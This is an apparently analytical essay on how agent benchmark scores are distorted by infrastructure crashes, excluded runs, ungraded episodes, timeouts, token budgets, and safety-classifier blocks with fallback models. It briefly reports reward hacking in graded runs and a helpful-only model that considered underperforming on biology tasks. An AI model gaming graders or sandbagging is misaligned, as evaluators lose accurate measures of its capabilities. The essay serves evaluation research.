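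Parts of the environment besides memory also matter. Buchanan and colleagues describe how Z.ai installed a system utility whose absence had crashed the agent, and limited the number of processor cores visible to one task so that it stopped running out of memory. Z.ai reported that its environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

### Filtering out 27% of trials

Buchanan and colleagues also analyzed why agents fail on Terminal-Bench. They kept only trials that ended in a pass, a completed but wrong answer, or a timeout. They removed the rest, about 27% of the trials they started with, as infrastructure failures, including provider interruptions, authentication errors and sandbox crashes.

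The filter suits their purpose of describing how agents fail when the equipment works. Among the failed trials that remained, more than half were timeouts, but that share might not hold for all the trials. Suppose 60% of the remaining trials passed and exactly half of the failures were timeouts. Timeouts would make up 26% of all failures if the missing 27% of trials had all ended in wrong answers, and 74% if they had all timed out. The pass rate could be anywhere from 44% to 71%, depending on how many of the missing trials would have passed.

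The true figures are probably not at those extremes. An authentication error usually happens before the agent has done anything, so it is unlikely to depend on how well the agent would have performed. A sandbox crash is more worrying because the agent may have caused it. The filter excludes trials based on how they ended, regardless of the cause, so a trial in which the agent exhausts the memory and crashes its sandbox can be excluded instead of counted as a failure. Without a breakdown of the 27% by cause and by agent, a reader cannot tell how much of the loss is harmless or whether it affected some agents more than others.

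### Who decides whose fault it was

Evaluators usually classify crashes themselves and sometimes disagree. Anthropic treated a container killed for using too much memory as an infrastructure error, while Liu and colleagues scored the same kind of event as the agent's failure. Both choices are defensible. Liu and colleagues were testing whether agents could make programs faster on a machine with fixed memory, so staying within the limit was part of the task. Anthropic wanted to measure coding ability, and its limits were stricter than the leaderboard's.

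The error message may not be enough to identify the cause. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) includes a rubric for labeling faults in agent runs. It treats a full disk as an external fault if someone else managed the machine, and as the agent's fault if the agent had filled the disk with logs. Some runs have no recorded explanation. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) accounts for 105 extra attempts during its experiments. The logs recorded an explicit provider fault for 49 of them, and validation checks had blocked another 11. The other 45 had no exit status or stated reason, and the researchers left their cause unresolved.

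*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing servers and networks, avoids some of these judgements by treating failures according to when they happen. If the environment fails before the agent starts work, the evaluators retry without recording a score. Once the agent has started, they grade whatever state it leaves behind. If the agent has damaged the environment so much that the grader cannot run, the attempt gets zero. An agent therefore cannot get a retry by breaking its environment. However, a hardware fault halfway through a run also counts against the agent, even if the agent did not cause it.

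Some rerun rules let a model retry after its own mistakes. *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of agents that search the files on a personal computer, reruns attempts that end in an empty answer or one the grader cannot parse, but counts wrong answers as failures. If a model produces unusable output in 20% of attempts and answers correctly in half of the others, it scores 40% when unusable outputs count as failures. Rerunning those attempts until the output is usable raises the score to 50%.

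If one of Inspect's built-in scorers cannot find an answer in the model's output, it marks the answer incorrect, but if the grader is another model and its verdict is unreadable, the sample gets no score. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples, of which one is correct, one is incorrect, one hits an error and one has an unreadable verdict. If the evaluation continues past the error, the reported accuracy is 50%, because only the first two samples count. If the error happened while the agent was working, the evaluator can instead choose to score the unfinished work. If that work is judged incorrect, accuracy falls to about 33%.

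### Publishing the exclusions

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that send email, shop and make bookings for a user. The researchers work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, one of the assistants, so readers have good reason to ask which runs they left out. The study compared six configurations in a simulated world, running each on 294 tasks three times, for 882 runs per configuration. It set a separate rule for each cause of problems in a run.

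| What went wrong | What the researchers did | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The test setup failed | Reran the task on a clean account | No column in the table of counts |
| The wrong server handled part of a run | Reran it, up to three times | 53 for one model, 0 for the rest |
| Grading was inconclusive, mostly because two graders disagreed | Left the run ungraded and did not rerun it | 8 to 26 per configuration |
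| The simulated user gave a wrong answer that could have changed a grade | Excluded the run only from the affected measure | 1 to 10 per configuration |

The last rule keeps more data than excluding every run in which the simulated user made a mistake. If an assistant emailed a stranger before the mistake, the email still counted as a violation, because the mistake could not have caused it.

The researchers also tested two other rules for handling the simulated user's errors. Keeping every affected run changed no configuration's results by more than 0.8 points. Excluding every run with any such error, whether or not it mattered, changed none by more than 2 points. The rankings stayed the same under both rules.

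Missing grades cannot explain Fo's lead over OpenClaw, an open-source competitor, and readers can check this from the public counts. Each configuration had 180 planned runs containing a trap, such as an outsider asking the assistant to email someone the user had not approved. Fo had 10 violations in 172 graded runs, and OpenClaw had 46 in 174. Even if all eight of Fo's missing runs were violations and none of OpenClaw's six were, Fo would still have avoided violations in 90% of runs, compared with 74% for OpenClaw. The gap in the first row of the table matters more, because reruns after a setup failure can introduce the bias in the worked example without leaving any missing results.

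For eight agents that ran three times on each of 32 tasks, Liu and colleagues report 768 scored runs and 427 unused ones. API failures ended 215 of the unused runs, and infrastructure cancellations ended 108. Another 65 were valid but surplus, because the researchers always kept the three most recent valid runs. That rule prevents anyone from choosing runs by their scores. Long, difficult runs could still be more exposed to API failures, but readers can at least use the counts to judge how large the resulting bias could be.

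METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, gives a less detailed account of its restarts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. These should take about a day, but METR often has to restart because its infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing, and the evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. In this description, METR does not give the number of restarts or say whether it replaces only the broken runs. Rerunning a task after repairing it also differs from rerunning it after a network fault, because the repair can change what the task measures.

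### Investigating only the disappointing runs

Even a fair rule for excluding faulty runs biases the score if the evaluator applies it only to runs that failed. Suppose 60 of 100 runs passed, and a network fault affected six of the passes and four of the failures, or 10% of each. An evaluator who checks every run excludes all ten and gets 54 out of 90, or 60%. An evaluator who checks only the failures excludes four runs, all correctly under the rule, and gets 60 out of 96, or 62.5%.

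Checking only the failures also misses faults that help the model, such as the broken build on the Terminal-Bench typesetting task. METR checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish, since a shortage would make the score too low. It also checks whether any runs passed by reward hacking, or satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended, which would make the score too high.

A low overall score can prompt the same one-sided search. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers used. A model that scores 3 points below expectations may just have been unlucky. But if its developer looks for infrastructure faults, it will probably find some, because most large evaluations have them. A competitor's model that got a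 lucky score may never get the same inspection, even if its runs had as many faults.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, a high score may be more likely than a low one to prompt an investigation. If a developer hopes to show that its model cannot break into networks, a low score supports that conclusion, so the developer has less reason to check how many of the failed attacks were crashes.

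## Timeouts and episodes that are never graded

A crash usually leaves an error message that an evaluator can count, but a result can also go missing without a visible error. The agent may finish normally without the grader running, or it may reach a time or token limit before it finishes. In both cases, the software often records the result as an ordinary failure.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score. Its breakdown has 51 entries because it counts one repository twice. In 11 entries, the code silently included serious failures in the score. In 31, it dropped failures without a visible counter, and in the other nine it logged them separately from the score.

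### An agent that was graded half the time

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), hosted at Princeton University, publishes agents' scores and full logs of their runs. The paper that introduced it, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, presents HAL's shared software as a way to eliminate common implementation bugs. One of HAL's benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, has 50 tasks in which an agent helps a simulated customer with flight reservations. HAL ran the same models in a harness written for this benchmark (Tool-Calling) and in one meant for any benchmark (Generalist).

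The choice of harness seemed to matter a lot. On HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page in early 2026, o4-mini at high reasoning effort ranked first with 56% under Tool-Calling. The same model ranked 24th out of 26 with 18% under the other harness.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed the results from HAL's logs without running any agents. The audit focused on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. Across the nine models that HAL had run in both harnesses, the Generalist harness scored 13 points lower than the other on these tasks.

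The gap arose because TAU-bench calculates a grade only when an episode formally finishes. An episode finishes when the agent calls a terminating tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer answers a message with a stop marker. The Generalist works through its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually does not reply to this unexpected message with the stop marker, so the episode never formally finishes, the grader never checks the database, and HAL stores a zero. The ungraded episodes contained a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so these agents had not run out of time.

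Liu could tell which episodes had a real grade because of another fault in the logs. The grader replays the reference solution in the same environment the agent used to work out what the database should look like, and HAL recorded those actions as if the agent had taken them. A copy of the reference solution in a log is therefore evidence that the grader ran. Counting episodes as graded if they had either this copy in the log or a positive grade, 98% of Tool-Calling episodes and 51% of Generalist episodes were graded.

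Liu then replayed the agents' actions and applied the benchmark's grading rule to the episodes it had not graded. Across all its runs on the 41 tasks, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%. Tool-Calling's accuracy barely changed, so the two agents, previously 13 points apart, were tied.

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
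| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but several of the remaining gaps are too small to mean much with 40 to 82 Generalist episodes per model. Grading all the episodes reverses 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings (14%) among the benchmark's 27 archived runs.

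Dropping the ungraded episodes would not have fixed the score. If the graded fraction on these 41 tasks was also 51%, the Generalist passed about 59% of its graded episodes (30 out of 51) and would have passed about 27% of the ungraded ones (13 out of 49). The complete-case score of 59% would then have been 16 points too high, while the published score was 13 points too low.

The 43% also needs careful interpretation. On many of the 41 tasks, the reference solution only reads the database, so an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it does nothing else. Most of the Generalist's gain came from these tasks. TAU-bench applies the same rule to Tool-Calling, so the comparison is fair, but passing one of these tasks is weak evidence of ability.

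Liu therefore looked separately at tasks that require a change to the database, which an agent fails if it does nothing. The Generalist's accuracy on these tasks rose from 28% to 33%. The required change appears in the agent's log for all 23 of the ungraded episodes that passed. HAL had clearly recorded some solved tasks as failures, but the gain was smaller on tasks that require a database change, so the tie is weaker evidence that the two harnesses are equally good at changing reservations.

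The offline grading is more likely to be too harsh than too generous. When Liu tested it on Generalist episodes that already had a grade, it matched 84% of the grades, and in almost all the other cases it failed an episode that the original grader had passed. The offline grading also assumed that the benchmark's answers were correct. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks, including reference solutions that contradict the airline's own policy (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*).

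Liu reported the problem on September 3, 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced it on their archive and added a notice to the leaderboard, dated October 5, saying that the Generalist's scores are a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. As of November 3, they had not changed the scores.

### The graded fraction as a diagnostic

If HAL had printed the graded fraction next to each score, readers could have spotted the problem immediately. With only 51% of episodes graded, a score of 30% could have been as high as 79% if every ungraded episode had passed, while Tool-Calling's range is only about 2 points wide. The 13-point gap between the two scores therefore means very little. The graded fraction halved when the harness changed, even though the models and tasks were the same, which suggests a mismatch between the harness and the grader.

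Evaluators need to base the fraction of episodes graded on evidence that the grader ran. HAL had a stored score for every episode, so counting scores would have given 100%. Completion records can also overstate the fraction. In *Mingbird* (2026), a comparison of harnesses for small models, one harness lost its connection to the model in eight of 72 runs and recorded all eight as completed. Those eight runs all used models with 4 or 12 billion parameters rather than 35 billion, so counting them as failures would lower only the smaller models' scores.

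The graded fraction also does not show when a grader runs but gets the answer wrong. Liu found an example in τ²-bench (tau2-bench), a later benchmark in the same family as TAU-bench. Its software includes a command for regrading saved episodes with newer grading code, so that old results stay comparable with new ones. For some telecom episodes, recorded in "solo" mode, the command has to rebuild the environment with both the customer's and the agent's tools. It recognized this mode by checking for one particular agent name.

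Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt their environments without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to those tools returned a "not found" message. The command printed a warning each time but continued, then graded environments in which none of those actions had taken effect. It raised no error, although the four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, including one from 99% to 17%. A companion file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which confirms that the name check caused the drops.

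Every episode in those four files has a grade, so the graded fraction is 100%. A better warning sign would be the share of replayed calls that return something different from the original run. An outside contributor has proposed a change that reports how many calls differ and can stop the regrading if too many do.

Even a regrade that works as intended can change what a score means. Between two versions, τ²-bench changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. Applying the new criteria to four older files changed the results of 77 of 800 episodes, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

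### When a timeout is a failure

Timeouts are often much more common than crashes. They made up more than half of the Terminal-Bench failures that Buchanan and colleagues analyzed. Their share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code, although the models also differed between harnesses.

Whether a timeout is a missing result depends on the quantity being estimated. If a company wants to know how often an agent fixes a bug within 15 minutes, a timeout counts as a failure. If a safety evaluator wants to know whether the agent can break into a network at all, a timeout is a censored observation. Kirgis and colleagues draw the same distinction for token budgets. A budget that halts the agent early distorts a test of general hacking ability, but it is part of what is being measured if the benchmark evaluates a specific combination of model, harness and budget.

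*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) defines T as the amount of interaction an agent needs to succeed and C as the point at which the evaluator stops it. The evaluator sees only the smaller value, min(T, C), so a run stopped at C is censored, meaning it shows only that T is greater than C. A run in which the agent gives up or submits a wrong answer before the limit is not censored, because more time would not have changed the result.

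Some timeouts are caused more by the service than by the model. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a software vulnerability is exploitable, has a ten-minute limit. Kimi K2.6 timed out mainly because of long analyses of large codebases, while MiniMax-M2.7 timed out mostly because of slow API responses. A customer who depends on the same API would care about both, but in a test of ability, MiniMax's timeouts are closer to infrastructure failures.

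A run that times out can still be graded. Terminal-Bench grades the state the agent left behind, and 11.8% of graded timeouts pass. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data-science benchmark, instead marks the run as a timeout without grading it, even if the agent has already produced a submission file.

The choice of rule can change which model ranks first. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get research software running and lists results by how each run stopped. Limits on time or steps ended 20 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 51 runs and 26 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 51.

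| Rule for runs that a limit stopped | GPT-5.3-Codex | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the state they left | 26 of 51 (51%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |
| Count them as failures | 19 of 51 (37%) | 20 of 51 (39%) |
| Drop them | 19 of 31 (61%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

The first two differences are one or two runs, so neither is much evidence of which model is better. The 19-point lead in the last row appears only because the rule removes 26 of DeepSeek's runs, more than half, and 22 of those were failures.

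### Success as a function of budget

Buchanan and colleagues also reran some agents with up to 32 times the standard time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline harness. The longer limit closed that gap and shrank GPT-5.4 mini's from 30 points to 5, so Codex was mostly faster rather than more capable. At the longest limit, almost no runs timed out except those of a few small models, so most of the remaining failures were genuine failures of the model and harness together.

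An evaluator can present both findings as a single curve of success against budget. Suppose N runs all have the same limit. For each run i, let sᵢ be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it did not, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens (or minutes) it had used when it first succeeded. The share of runs that had succeeded by budget t is

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where the last term is 1 if the success came within t and 0 otherwise. This is the definition that McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use for pass-or-fail tasks.

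Timeouts leave no gap in this curve for any budget up to the limit, because a run stopped at the limit had not succeeded at any earlier point. Suppose 100 runs have a one-hour limit, and 30 succeed within 15 minutes, 44 within 30 minutes and 50 within the hour. Another 20 end in a wrong answer, and the limit stops the remaining 30. The success rate within 30 minutes is exactly 44%. With unlimited time it could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, but the lower part of that range is more plausible if the curve has almost levelled off by the end of the hour.

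Evaluators can draw the curve from runs they already have. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of agents that write bug-finding tools, applied cutoffs of 10 to 50 minutes to existing runs rather than rerunning the agents with shorter deadlines, and kept all 300 tasks in every denominator. An agent told it has ten minutes might use a quicker approach, so the early part of the curve may understate what it could do under a real ten-minute limit.

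Existing runs also cannot show what would happen above their limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) makes this point about DeepSeek v4 Pro on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The model's curve was almost flat, but its runs had a low spending cap, so there was little high-budget activity to examine. Most models on the benchmark levelled off within about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new challenges after 800.

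McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, counted a curve as having levelled off if its growth over the last doubling of the budget was less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models they tested on Terminal-Bench were still improving at 10 million tokens. Going from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the range in typical evaluations, to 10 million added 1.3 points on average. That is a 37% increase in the budget, and the same rate of growth would add about 9 points over a tenfold increase. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points.

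Some of these gains come from extra guesses. The researchers let agents submit up to 999 answers per run and gave credit if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when agents learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they did not. An attacker often finds out whether an exploit has worked, so the higher figure may be more relevant to hacking tests, but a student sitting an exam gets only one answer.

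In tests of dangerous capabilities, a tight limit makes a model look safer. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The missing results therefore tend to come from the tasks that matter most for judging how much harm a model could do.

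The same page estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, at which the most capable models succeed 80% of the time. The estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

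## Refusals in tests of capability

A model might not attempt a task even with working equipment and plenty of time. The model itself may decline (a model refusal), or a filter outside the model may stop the request or the answer (a provider block). The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens text for forbidden topics. When the tested model is blocked, a second and usually weaker model may answer instead (a fallback).

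### What each one looks like in a log

| Event | What reaches the evaluator | What a careless harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | An ordinary reply that declines the task | A wrong answer |
| Provider block | A reason for the block, but no answer | A successful call with an empty reply |
| Fallback | An ordinary answer, with the switch noted elsewhere | A pass or failure by the tested model |

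Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is the best-documented case. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but adds classifiers that block high-risk topics. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a blocked request in Anthropic's apps goes to the company's latest Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user sees a notice. The API blocks the request and gives a reason by default, but developers can opt in to fall back to another model.

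Some other interfaces always use fallback and emit a separate event. The Claude Code harness was one of them, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The answer text did not mention the switch between models, so evaluators had to search the logs for the tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered.

An empty reply can distort even a simple measurement. AI Stupid Level, a site that tracks model performance, reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, averaged 120 words per coding task. That average covers five of seven tasks because the provider declined the other two. Counting those two as zero-word replies would have lowered the average to 86.

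### Why blocks gather in dangerous subjects

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and because harmful requests can look like ordinary research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore gave the biology classifier a wide safety margin, so it also blocked requests that were very likely harmless. Other classifiers covered chemistry, cybersecurity and the development of frontier language models. Developers test for dangerous capabilities in these same subjects, so the classifiers can block the test questions whose results safety evaluators most need.

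The share of blocked requests varies widely with the subject. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the average at under 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, its test of office work. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

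Blocking also tends to increase with a model's ability. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that biology and chemistry questions do not trigger fallback in Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic considers that model less dangerous in those subjects. A biology leaderboard that counts blocks as failures could therefore rank a more dangerous model below a less dangerous one.

Blocks also vary by subject within biology. LatchBio, a biology software company, collected 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks. The model almost always refused tasks about pathogens but never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio found it hard to compare the abilities of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 because few results remained and the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty.

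The refusal rate also depended on the harness. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests that a classifier had blocked the question itself. On the other benchmarks, most refusals came after the agent had started work. The median of these runs had executed four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens before the refusal.

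A block halfway through a run can depend on what the agent has done, so even among runs of the same item, results may be missing not at random. In 40% of these runs, the agent had opened a common type of biological data file. If the contents of such files trigger the classifier, an agent that reaches the data is more likely to be stopped than one that gets stuck earlier. Dropping the blocked runs would then remove some of the more promising attempts.

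### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Vals AI ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% with the fallback (second place) and 55.56% without it (94th place). On the overall Vals Index, it scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it.

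The share of questions that Fable 5 answered itself can be estimated from the two GPQA scores. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the 37.6-point difference between them, so the classifiers diverted at least 37.6% of the questions. They diverted at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%. The score of 55.56% greatly understates Fable 5's ability in science, but 93.18% is not its own score, since Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers.

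The overall index barely moved because Opus 4.8 contributed only 0.22 points to it. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA and Terminal-Bench 2.1. A reader who saw only the index would not have known how much the scoring rule mattered on science questions.

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a single blended score of 64.9, which put it first, nearly 5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is part of the index, Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as the fallback. Fable 5's own correct answers therefore account for at least 44 points. Opus 4.8 scored just under 46% on the whole exam. If it did equally well on the diverted questions, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would still have been ahead with refusals counted as failures.

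Agents' Last Exam tests models on long tasks with checkable outcomes. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that Opus 4.8 took over partway through.

| Tasks | Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 on diverted tasks) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | – |
| All | 22.0% | 24.0% |

These figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, the combined pass rate would be 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

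The lower score on diverted tasks could mean that those tasks were harder or that Opus 4.8 handled them less well than Fable 5 would have. GPT-5.5's results support the second explanation. It scored slightly higher on all the tasks than on those that Fable 5 answered alone, so it must have done at least as well on the diverted tasks as on the rest. The difference is small, though, and tasks that are easy for GPT-5.5 may still be hard for Fable 5.

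Fable 5 has no verified score on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to expose its private questions on those terms.

### Later versions of Fable

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores and the number of fallback-assisted attempts, so readers can work out how Fable 5.1 did alone. The effect was largest on SRE Bench (SRE is site reliability engineering, or keeping online services running).

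| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 267 | 262 |
| Attempts that used fallback | 23 | 195 |
| Score with fallback | 85.02% | 22.90% |
| Score with fallback-assisted attempts as failures | 79.03% | 10.69% |
| Pass rate when Fable 5.1 worked alone | 86.5% (211 of 244) | 41.8% (28 of 67) |
| Pass rate when fallback assisted | 70% (16 of 23) | 16% (32 of 195) |

Fable 5.1 scores 11%, 23% or 42% on SRE Bench, depending on how refusals are counted. The 42% covers only the 67 attempts that Fable 5.1 completed alone, and it is probably not a good estimate for the whole benchmark. Long tasks give the classifiers more chances to fire, so if long tasks are also harder, those 67 attempts were easier than average.

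Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so comparing Anthropic's results for the two gives a more direct estimate of how much the safeguards lower scores. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench and that Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards.

Evaluators also measure the use of fallback in different ways. Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens for Fable 5.1, but its 8% figure for Fable 5 was a share of tasks. Fallback did not necessarily become rarer, because a diverted question with a short answer adds few tokens.

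Evaluators do not appear to have published scores with and without fallback for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, or for rivals such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the two models again share an underlying model. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that one or the other leads on 13 of 15 score lines in the launch comparison. Mythos 5.2 leads on cybersecurity and protein design, and Fable 5.2 on coding. The tally fairly summarizes the underlying model's ability, but most customers can use only Fable 5.2 and will not get the Mythos results.

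### Four quantities behind one score

Let a be the share of items that the tested model answers itself, and p its pass rate on those items. The other items are blocked and go to a fallback model, which has a pass rate of q on them. Let m be the pass rate the tested model would have had on the blocked items. An evaluator could report any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers | SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 |
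|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying ability | a × p + (1 − a) × m | What could the model do if nothing stopped it? | 11% to 85% |
| Ability on answered items | p | How well does it do the work it accepts? | 42% |
| Service with fallback | a × p + (1 − a) × q | What does a user of both models receive? | 23% |
| Service without fallback | a × p | What does a user of this model alone receive? | 11% |

Underlying ability matters to anyone planning for stolen weights, a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) or a release with looser safeguards. Outside testers usually cannot measure it because they do not know m. For SRE Bench, the worst-case range is 11% to 85%, but if Fable 5.1 would have done at least as well on the blocked attempts as the fallback models did, its ability is at least 23%.

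A model's score on the items it answered is useful to a customer whose work rarely triggers the classifiers. It can also be used to compare models if they are all scored on the same items, as in Agents' Last Exam. If one model were scored on the seven tasks it answered and another on all hundred, any difference in their scores would mostly reflect the difference in tasks.

Service with fallback is the right measure for someone who uses the app, where the switch to the fallback model is automatic. But it measures two models together. A developer can raise the score by improving only the fallback model, and a leaderboard that lists the score under one model's name credits that model with the other's answers.

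Service without fallback describes the API's default behaviour. It also suits a buyer who is paying for Fable's particular abilities and already has access to Opus. It is unsuitable as a measure of how much science the model knows, because it counts a blocked question as a wrong answer.

Changing the safeguards can alter every quantity except underlying ability, even if the weights stay the same. In August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. If the classifiers had diverted 40% of the GPQA questions at launch and the update cut that share by 85%, the score without fallback would rise from 56% to about 87%. The real change may well have been smaller, because the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. Published scores should therefore include the test date as well as the model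 name.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is meant to measure what the model can do, so a low score caused by refusals is not evidence that the model is incapable. Suppose a model refuses 93 of 100 tasks and passes three of the other seven. It scores 3%, but it might have scored as high as 96% if it had attempted every task.

The model also learns to refuse during training, so it can still refuse when the classifiers are switched off. Developers therefore test a helpful-only version, which they train to comply with harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its automated tests on known biological weapons and for its expert red-teaming, in which specialists probed the model for dangerous help. It ran the automated tests related to novel weapons on the final Mythos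 5 because it judged that refusals would not lower those scores.

The helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic concluded that this did not significantly affect its findings. Underperformance is harder to detect than refusal because a deliberately weak answer is graded like any other, so the share of answers graded stays at 100%. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, although it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

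*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for that expectation. In its tests, Llama 3 models fine-tuned to be helpful-only refused much less but answered multiple-choice chemistry questions just as accurately. However, these questions test knowledge, not the ability to carry out the longer practical tasks that matter most for weapons.

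Their main proposal is for developers to report dangerous-capability results both before and after safeguards. To illustrate this, they gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused, and 39 open-ended questions that resembled dangerous requests.

| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
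| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Distinguishing o1 from the other two models requires both measures, because its accuracy is similar to GPT-4o's and its compliance rate is similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro's. If 60% accuracy is the most a regulator would accept, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release. For o1, the priority is to keep attackers from stealing the weights or stripping out the safeguards. The compliance rates are rough, since 10–15% of 39 questions is only four to six answers. The method also relies on questions that do not trigger safeguards, so it might not have worked on Fable 5 at launch.

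Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported both kinds of result. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic reported results from a "low-refusal" version without stating how often it refused. Meta described some Llama 3.1 tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. OpenAI came closest to the proposal by publishing detailed results for o1 before and after adding safeguards.

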